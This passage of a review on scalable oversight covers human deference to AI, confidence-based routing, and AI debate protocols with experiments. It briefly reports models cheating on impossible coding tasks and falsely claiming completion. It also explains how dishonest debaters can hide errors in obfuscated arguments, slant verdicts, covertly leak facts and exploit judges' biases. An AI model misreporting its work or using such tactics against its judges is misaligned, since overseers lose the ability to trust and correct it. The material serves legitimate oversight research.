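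That strategy can beat both the person and the model without any real oversight. Suppose a person thinks they know the answer to 40 of 100 four-option questions and is right about 36 of those. If they guess on the other 60, they get about 15 more right, for a total of 51. If they instead accept the answers of a model that is right 65% of the time on every kind of question, they get 39 more right, for a total of 75:

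| Model's accuracy | Person alone | Person who defers when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 51% | 75% |
| 95% | 51% | 93% |

The team scores ten points higher than the weaker model alone. It scores two points lower than the stronger model alone, because the person overrules that model on some questions it answered correctly. With either model, the person catches no mistakes on the 60 questions they know nothing about.

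On QuALITY, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy. People had no time to read the story they were asked about, so they couldn't have known many of the answers. Recchia and colleagues' explanation therefore doesn't account for the improvement there.

They then ran their own experiments with two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who chatted with it were right 69%. People who were also shown the model's arguments for both options reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

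In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look into to help them check its answer.

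The list didn't improve accuracy. People who received it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have made them right 75% of the time. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right, but only if research would have been likely to contradict a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research turns up a contradiction for 5% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Finding no contradiction should raise confidence only to about 78%, and finding one should lower it to about 43%.

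A person who updated in this way would become slightly more confident in most wrong answers and much less confident in a few. On the log-odds scale that Recchia and colleagues used, the large falls would outweigh the small rises, so average confidence in wrong answers would fall. Instead it rose, which supports their view that people gave too much weight to whatever seemed to confirm the answer. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and misleading sources for a few of them could also have raised the average.

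These are old models, and Recchia and colleagues caution that their results are weak evidence about more elaborate methods. Their recommendation to compare any method with simply accepting the model's answer still applies to newer models, and that baseline becomes harder to beat as models improve. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

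### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way for people and an AI system together to outperform the AI alone. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI system searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict.

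Over 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of several online workers was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct sentences, or 1.6% of the total.

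The researchers next tested nine ways of using the AI's work to help workers with those sentences. A separate group of workers tried each one, and another group had no help. Individual workers without help were right 69.3% of the time. The only method that significantly improved accuracy, to 73.3%, was showing workers a list of the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict.

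This happened because of how people used the help when the AI was wrong. When workers saw only the quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict was right, and was no worse than usual where it was wrong. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% where the AI was right but fell significantly where it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues' participants were closer to this second situation, because they always saw GPT-4's answer before doing their research.

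When Jain and colleagues collected more verdicts from workers who saw the quotations, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. The quotations may not account for all of the improvement from 89.3%, because some of these workers had practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, a combination of the AI and more practised workers reached 90.3% without any help. The comparison of 73.3% with 69.3% is better evidence that the quotations helped, because those groups worked at the same time.

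By the later round, unassisted workers' accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing workers the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. Help that works for beginners may therefore need replacing once they have learned the task.

Sending people only the uncertain cases also limits how much they can correct. The AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them on the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so were on sentences where it was more confident, which no worker would see. Even if the workers were always right, the combined accuracy would be only about 93.5%. To catch the remaining errors, someone would also have to check the answers the AI was more confident about.

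The answer key came from more careful human raters, so some of the AI's confident errors could be mistakes in the key. Jain and colleagues' result still shows that people can help a system that is more accurate than they are, if the system's confidence reliably indicates where it fails.

### When the parts don't add up

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these methods would work for some of the judgments that matter most. They consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research and use the results to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe to deploy. The research could look convincing and be wrong even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

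Current models already give reviewers reason to be careful. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. A reviewer can catch these failures by running the code, but a bad judgment about what an experiment means is much harder to catch.

A *fuzzy* task lacks clear standards of success, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate between AI systems all rely on a person being able to give a clear and correct judgment on each part of a task. But splitting up a fuzzy task often produces parts that are also fuzzy. For example, somebody deciding whether a new agent is safe has to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model is to that agent. Experts could disagree about this even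 after checking every line of the code.

Splitting the task would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research. If an expert misjudges how relevant one experiment is, every conclusion that depends on that experiment may be wrong.

Judging each part correctly isn't enough either, because somebody has to combine the results. Ten studies might all support the conclusion that an agent is safe but rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe agent passes every test while an unsafe one has an independent 50% chance of passing each one. After ten passes, the probability that the agent is unsafe is about 0.1%.

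Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten tests is wrong, in which case an unsafe agent would pass them all. The probability that the agent is unsafe is then about 9%. Another 90 tests based on the same theory would hardly change that probability.

An evaluator who treated the ten tests as independent would be about 90 times too optimistic, even though every test was run and reported correctly. The shared assumption in this example is known and quantified, but Bowkis and colleagues expect real research to contain shared assumptions that nobody has noticed, partly because copies of the same model would do much of the work. They argue that existing oversight methods cannot satisfactorily combine uncertain results that depend on one another.

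One response is to base the decision on fewer studies, so that people can examine how they are connected. An AI agent could pick out the most important ones, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a small number of new studies that capture what the larger body of research found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. Its success would show how much of the research the new studies had preserved, but not whether the original conclusions were right.

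## Debate between AI systems: the protocol and its guarantees

An AI critic may mislead a judge with false criticisms. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to answer them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this game:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things.
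4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so neither profits from helping the other to mislead the judge.

Developers would train a model by having it play this game against itself, as they had already done with chess and Go. The trained model could then answer questions without holding a debate each time. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested for each kind of question.

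In one of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate after the passport argument would have picked Alaska, so the debate should continue until one debater has no reply left, even if the judge feels sure earlier. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything in favour of either place, and a debater who leaves one flaw unanswered loses.

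### A dispute over a million numbers

A judge can settle a very large question by following one line of argument. Suppose one system, Alice, states the total of 1,048,576 numbers, and another, Bob, says it is wrong. Alice must then state the sum of each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two sums add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two sums is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge looks it up.

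With eight numbers, the same dispute takes three rounds. The numbers are 3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4, 6 and 2, which add up to 30, but Alice claims 31.

| Round | Alice's claims | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first four add up to 17 and the last four to 14 | The last four |
| 2 | The fifth and sixth add up to 5, the seventh and eighth to 9 | The seventh and eighth |
| 3 | The seventh is 6 and the eighth is 3 | The eighth |

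The judge sees that the eighth number is 2, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra 1 somewhere else, but she couldn't get rid of it. If she had said 30 and kept to the truth, Bob would have had no false half to choose.

For the long list, the judge does 20 additions and looks up one number, instead of adding up more than a million numbers. The judge never learns the correct total, only that Alice's is wrong. The debaters do the rest of the work, since Bob can choose the half that contains the error only if he can add up the list himself.

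### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, to work out what a perfect debate could settle. They modeled the judge as an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

A single adviser who writes out a proof can convince such a judge of a "yes" answer to any problem in *NP*, the class of problems whose "yes" answers always have proofs that are quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger, although nobody has proved it.

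An opponent can help a judge check a claim that has no known short proof. For example, there are about 10³⁰ whole numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, and nobody knows a short written proof of exactly how many are prime. If Alice and Bob disagreed about the count, they could halve the disputed range each round. After about 100 rounds, one number would be left, and the judge would only have to test whether it is prime. Similarly, a novice who can count the score of a Go game can tell which of two masters won, even without knowing which moves were good.

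These results assume that the judge never makes a mistake and that both debaters always find the best statement, which could take more computing power than any real system has. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and don't expect that systems developers can train will solve every problem in PSPACE.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judge checks only that step. If the computation has m elementary operations with two inputs each, the judge reads

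log₂(m) + 3 bits

The first part identifies for the judge the operation Bob is pointing to, and the other three bits are that operation's result and two inputs. For 2²⁰ operations, about a million, the total is 23 bits.

They prove that for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't do much better, because each bit at most doubles the number of places where the judge might look next, so reaching any part of a million-bit question takes about 20 bits. That is also why the dispute over the sum took 20 rounds.

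Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits to settle a million-bit question, however hard it is. That is somewhat optimistic, because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the question's length times a multiplier that depends on the problem. If checking the whole debate took n³ operations for a question of n bits, their formula would give 63 bits. This is still very little reading, but almost all of those bits only tell the judge where to look. The formula doesn't measure how hard the last step is to judge, which matters most for fuzzy tasks. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few checks.

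### Obfuscated arguments

Bob wins the dispute over the million numbers because he can add. Suppose he knows that Alice's total is wrong, perhaps from a quick test, but can't tell which half contains the one false number. If he guesses in every round, he will reach that number in only one debate out of 1,048,576. In all the others, the judge looks up a correct number and Alice wins.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this can happen in debates between people. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, found several tricks that helped dishonest debaters, and changed the rules to prevent them. For example, their rules for AI systems let a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, without access to what was said later, which makes it risky for the opponent to change the meaning of an earlier statement. But they found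 no rule that prevents the *obfuscated argument*, a false argument split into so many plausible parts that neither side can find the flaw with reasonable effort.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take an impractical amount of computing. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one in each round could find the factors.

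Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. They were more worried about the physics questions, for which they could build false arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build such an argument, the debater chooses a subclaim that supports the desired answer and is probably true if that answer is right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then assumes the subclaim and repeats the process. After ten repetitions, an argument for a wrong answer would contain about five false subclaims, and the debater wouldn't need to know which ones they were.

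Judges can't reject every long argument that would fail if one step were wrong, because some honest arguments are like that too. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all are true or that exactly one is false. If the judge checks 100 steps at random and finds no errors, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 53%. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side. They think this is probably too much to expect of a judge.

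They concluded that if the debaters have realistic computing power, we can trust only conclusions that the debaters would have the resources to verify in full. This shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, which is like NP except that the judge may use random numbers to check the proof. Debate therefore loses most of its theoretical advantage over a single adviser's written proof.

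### Writing out the whole argument

Debate can still save the judge's time on arguments that people could check in full. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out the complete argument before Bob points to a faulty step. She can't hide a flaw by splitting the argument further, because Bob can already check every step. The honest debater needs little more computing than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

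If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the number of human judgments needed would stay the same however long the argument was. A developer could then train a model to draft long contracts by showing human raters only a few sentences from each.

People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol has Alice predict how they would vote. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. If Bob doesn't dispute it, the protocol draws a result at random with those odds and continues from it. Both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither can control the draw.

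This version requires that small changes in people's judgments don't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. The probability of the final answer may change by at most K times the largest change in any single judgment's probability. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 separate judgments all go the same way. If each does so with probability 99.9%, the conclusion holds 37% of the time, but at 99.8% it holds only 14% of the time. A change of 0.1 percentage points in each judgment therefore changes the result by about 23 points, so K is above 230. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of K.

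The protocol needs a constant number of human judgments, but that number is very large. With the published constants and K = 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgments, because the protocol has to measure opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point. A tighter proof might greatly reduce that number, but the procedure is unaffordable under the current theorem.

The debaters must also be able to predict human judgments very accurately, and there must be an argument that people could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long for an AI system to write even when the system's own reasoning is short. Experts have the same difficulty when they recognise something at once but would need a very long explanation to justify it to a layperson.

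### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting the claim into parts to avoid writing everything out, but changes who has to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

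Alice now loses if she can't find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas in the original protocol Bob lost if he couldn't find the flaw in her argument. Suppose she claims that RSA-2048 has no factors below X and none above it. Bob can give each statement a probability of 50%, and Alice can't show which estimate is wrong because she doesn't know where the factors are either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the true ones, without using much more computing than she does.

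However, Alice can also lose when she is right. Suppose her argument needs all of its 100 subclaims, and all of them are true. Bob gives each one a probability of 99%. Alice may be unable to show that 99% is too low, but at that probability we would expect one subclaim to be false, and the argument would fail.

She would do better with an argument that needs only 80 of the 100 subclaims to be true. At Bob's odds, the chance that more than 20 are false is below 5%, even if the subclaims tend to fail together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *stable* if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly affect its conclusion.

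An honest prover who has a stable argument with solvable parts can win against any estimator. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones, although a true claim needs only one stable argument to succeed.

The main results cover problems where both yes and no answers have proofs that can be checked with the help of human judgments, a much narrower class than PSPACE. The results also assume that the players have found nearly the best strategies, and don't show that training would find them. Nobody has shown that the questions people most want to settle by debate, such as whether an AI system is safe to deploy, have stable arguments.

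According to the July 2026 version of the paper, the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error because it defined stability with conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others). Three of the six authors found and fixed the error. By contrast, Lean has checked a version of the 2023 paper's main theorem about disagreeing raters, with a slightly different protocol.

### A judge who makes mistakes

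Like the 2023 and 2025 papers, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgment as an *oracle*, a function that returns an answer to any question the judge asks it. The theorems in all three papers show that debate reaches the conclusion that follows from the oracle's answers. If nearly all experts share a false belief about one step, the protocol can work perfectly and still return their mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate could work with an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

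A dishonest debater can exploit a judge's mistakes even when they are very rare. Suppose the judge always misreads one of the million numbers, taking a smudged 7 for a 1. If the judge looked up numbers at random, this would almost never affect the verdict. But Alice can put her whole error in that number by claiming it is 1. Bob correctly directs the judge to it, the judge reads a 1, and Bob loses.

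Irving and colleagues recognised that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggest training judges, giving more weight to better ones, or taking a majority vote among several chosen at random. Suppose each judge is wrong about a random 1% of the 1,048,576 steps on which a debate could end. With a single judge, Alice has about 10,500 places to put an error. A majority of five judges who share the same false beliefs would be wrong about all 10,500 too, whereas if their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be wrong about only about ten. Alice could still exploit one of those ten if she found it.

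*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a single AI system defending a claim while a person checks parts of it. The mathematics accounts for the person's mistakes. For example, the system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap.

If one of 100 requirements fails, a random check misses it 99% of the time. The organiser would need 299 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to 5%, while checking each requirement once would take 100 checks and be certain to find the failure. An opponent who knew where the conflict was could expose it with a single check.

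When each check is more likely to find a problem, repeating it helps much more. Suppose a false claim has a 60% chance of passing one check, and the judge accepts it only if it passes all ten. If the checks are independent, it passes them all with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. But the 60% might instead be an average over false claims of different kinds, some of which exploit a misconception that affects every check:

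| False claims that exploit the misconception | Pass one check | Pass all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10% of them | 60% | 10% |
| 60% of them, and the rest always fail | 60% | 60% |

In the second row, claims that don't exploit the misconception pass each check about 56% of the time, and almost none pass all ten. More checks of the same kind would hardly help, as with the ten safety tests that relied on the same theory. In the last row, the nine additional checks make no difference.

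Zhang and colleagues require a limit on the chance that a false claim passes the next check, whatever happened in the earlier ones, so they don't need to assume that checks are independent. In the second row, 60% is not such a limit, because a false claim that has passed nine checks has about a 98% chance of passing the tenth. The organiser can justify a limit by drawing requirements at random from a complete list and comparing them with fixed records. A limit is much harder to justify for questions such as whether an experiment's result would apply elsewhere.

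More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the AI system answers adequately and the person checks correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes all ten checks only about 82% of the time.

Several small checks can still be better than one large one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). A person who redoes the whole calculation makes a mistake about 6% of the time, and so might accept a wrong product. Five quick random tests, each of which exposes a wrong product at least half the time, reduce the risk of accepting one to about 3%, even allowing for mistakes in the tests. But this result depends on the numbers they assumed for how demanding each task is. If the full calculation were half as demanding, it would also meet their 5% target.

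### The right verdict with a slant

A debate can also influence what judges believe about something other than the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true, but also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many pieces of evidence would prove that the bridge is unsafe, so the debater can choose the ones that suggest neglect, such as a crack beside a blocked drain, without saying anything false.

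Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the 2023 protocol in which Alice predicts people's judgments. Her predictions come from samples and are never exact, so the protocol tolerates small errors. Alice can shift every prediction slightly upwards if a hidden fact is true and slightly downwards if it is false. Small enough shifts barely change how often she wins, but they gradually reveal the fact to anyone who analyses the debate.

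The amount of information grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift. With K = 1, the theorem covers shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points, so it would take millions of steps to reveal much. In a debate in ordinary language, a single well-chosen example might be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone would be misled, because the hidden fact may be true and the judge may never notice the pattern.

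One proposal lets Bob challenge a series of predictions that lean in the same direction. Averaging over 100 predictions can expose a lean about ten times smaller than checking them one at a time can, but it gives the judge more work.

Barnes and Christiano had a related rule for debates in words, which lets debaters argue about whether the statements made in a round support the answer. An honest debater can therefore challenge a misleading implication, and this works when the implication concerns the question under debate. But Bob wins by showing that the bridge is safe, and gains nothing by defending the people who maintained it. A panel of judges could therefore agree that the bridge is unsafe and that neglect was the cause, although nobody had argued against the claim of neglect.

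## Debate in experiments

The theorems about debate describe ideal debaters and a judge modelled as an algorithm, so only experiments can show whether people judge more accurately after reading a debate between real AI systems. As in sandwiching, the researchers know the answers but the judges don't. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it.

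### Debates about a hidden text

The largest gains come from experiments in which the debaters can read a story and the judge can't. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues asked experienced human debaters to argue for opposing answers to questions about long stories. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debates between GPT-4 debaters didn't show the same advantage.

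A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues succeeded with AI debaters. The debaters could quote from the story, and software showed the judge which quotations were genuine.

| Help for the human judges | Judges right |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Consultancy | 78% |
| Debate | 88% |

Debate removed 70% of the errors that judges made on their own, and consultancy removed 45%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, as we would expect if true answers are easier to argue for.

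However, these judges lacked information rather than ability, since most adults could have answered the questions if they had read the story. If a debater quotes the line in which a captain admits selling his ship, the judge understands it at once, and the software has confirmed that the quote is genuine. The judge in the dispute over the million numbers likewise only had to look up one number. But a judge can read every line of a flawed proof and still not see the flaw, so a debater who quotes the faulty line may not convince them.

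Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can also read the passage. Some of the gain therefore comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge evaluate it.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on hidden-text questions and on tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics, coding and logic. Their judges were AI models weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers assigned the consultant an answer to defend. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on the hidden-text questions but had mixed results on the other tasks.

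Consultancy can be a weak baseline for debate. In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would be right on 50% of questions. If the consultant chose its own side and was correct 90% of the time, the same judge would be right on 90%. Experiments with assigned sides therefore measure how well judges cope with an adviser who often lies. That is a fair test if we fear deception, but it makes consultancy look worse than advice from a system that makes mistakes without trying to deceive.

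### Claims that people already have views about

In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on contested factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with judges who already held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On the COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream beliefs benefited most, by up to 15.2 points, while sceptics who had started out wrong improved by 4.7 points.

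Debate therefore helped people more when they already leaned towards the right answer. This matters for questions beyond a panel's expertise, where the experts themselves may start from a false belief.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied topics on which people's beliefs are weaker, such as quantum computers, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Each of 507 participants judged one case. They first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and then gave up because they were not viable. With this second choice, they also gave a confidence from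 0 to 100.

Next, the participant read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the specific question again. In the consultancy version, the participant questioned a single copy instead. Some of those who read a debate also discussed it with others, but only after giving their second answer.

| Help between the two answers | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
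| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, no discussion afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Carro and colleagues' main result is the second row, in which 19 people switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one. This improvement is statistically significant, but with only 92 people, the final accuracy of 57.6% is not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The group also started unusually low, perhaps by chance, which left it more room to improve.

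The three debate rows together are better evidence, because everyone in them had done the same thing before the debate. Of these 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. Fifty-eight switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. The gain of about ten points is smaller than the 16 in the main result but better supported.

With consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did, so a panel that relied on a single adviser would have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

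Among the 92, people who started with the false general belief went from 20.0% right before the debate to 44.4% after it, so most of them still gave the wrong answer. Those who started with the true belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Rahman and colleagues, however, had found the larger benefit among people with mainstream beliefs. Neither of Carro and colleagues' subgroup changes is significant on its own, and people who are mostly wrong have more room to improve.

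In another version, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they answered before reading. The difference could mean what they learned carried over, but it is not significant.

These questions resemble the hidden-text tasks more than they may seem to. The debaters knew facts that the judges didn't, and participants couldn't look anything up, though a few minutes with a search engine would have settled most of the questions. Some judges could check a claim against what they remembered, for instance about Concorde. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists verified them. One general statement they count as true, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, is open to dispute.

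### Votes by panels

To test panels, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and worked out how each group would have voted. The members of a group had no contact with each other.

| Rule | Panels right before the debate | Panels right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

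Weighted voting was the most accurate method tested with people. Most of its gain came from the debate, however, because weighting gave the correct answer for only two more panels than a simple majority did, both before and after the debate.

The majority's 62.5% is close to what Condorcet's theorem predicts. If three independent judges were each right 58.6% of the time, like the 324 people above, their majority would be right 62.8% of the time. So the people who read the same debate may have made fairly independent mistakes, unlike the AI judges in Kohli's panel. But 72 panels are too few to measure their independence well.

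After reading a debate, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in the analysis. An evaluator could accept the confident verdicts and send the remaining cases to someone else.

### What discussion added

The 127 people in the discussion condition then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes. Six switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Talking with two AI systems also raised confidence, from 71 to 76, and produced a small gain in accuracy that was not significant.

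This differs from Laughlin and Ellis's mathematical problems, where one correct member was generally enough for the group to reach the right answer. Someone who merely believes the right debater about supersonic flight has no proof to show the others.

Carro and colleagues examined discussion more closely in panels of AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed some copies to start from the true general belief and others from the false one. Each copy read a debate and voted, and then the copies exchanged arguments. In panels of three, copies in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for copies in the majority.

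The minority copies also gave way more often when they were right:

| Panel | Minority judge gives up the right answer | Minority judge gives up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference for three copies is not statistically significant. If it is real, agreement reached by discussion can be evidence against the verdict. Suppose the three copies split two to one, the majority has a 60% chance of being right, and the lone judge then concedes. Such concessions happen 17.7% of the time when the majority is right and 25.8% when it is wrong, so the odds that the majority is right are multiplied by 0.69, and its chance of being right drops to about 51%. In the mixed panel, the same concession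 would raise that chance to about 67%.

A unanimous verdict after discussion is weaker evidence than the same verdict from judges who voted separately. It may mean that somebody explained the answer, or only that the minority gave in. An evaluator can distinguish these cases more easily by recording votes before the discussion and asking judges who switched why they did.

Results looked even worse when three copies had to reach a consensus. The share of correct panels fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, or by 19 of 386 panels. But Carro and colleagues counted the roughly 16 panels that failed to agree as wrong. Much of the drop may come from that rule and not from correct judges being talked out of their answers.

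Discussion helped the panels that mixed different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% with seven judges. These judges' instructions also included different demographic descriptions, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped.

Single AI judges gained less from the debates than people did. When the judges were not instructed to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debates. Gemma-3-4B, a small model with more room to improve, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

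### Arguments that exploit judges' biases

A debate can fail when one side argues in a way that appeals to judges regardless of the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people and 68 AI-written debates about detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the whole story and had to stick to its facts, while the judges saw only the debate. Each person judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

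Four of the debates were unaltered. In each of the others, one side's arguments targeted a known bias: giving too much weight to what comes first, preferring longer arguments, trusting jargon or overlooking fallacies. The altered side was right in half of these debates.

The alterations shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If judges would otherwise have split evenly, the altered side would have won about 59% of the time, whether or not it was right. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. Only the average effect was statistically significant, so the study does not show which kind of alteration works best.

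The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of ordinary attempts at persuasion, because the researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But training a model to win debates would also select for whatever sways judges, and the training could use far more judges.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so the gap could mean that people favour the first speaker or that the two stories in which that debater spoke second were harder than the other two. The researchers would have to show each story in both orders to separate these explanations.

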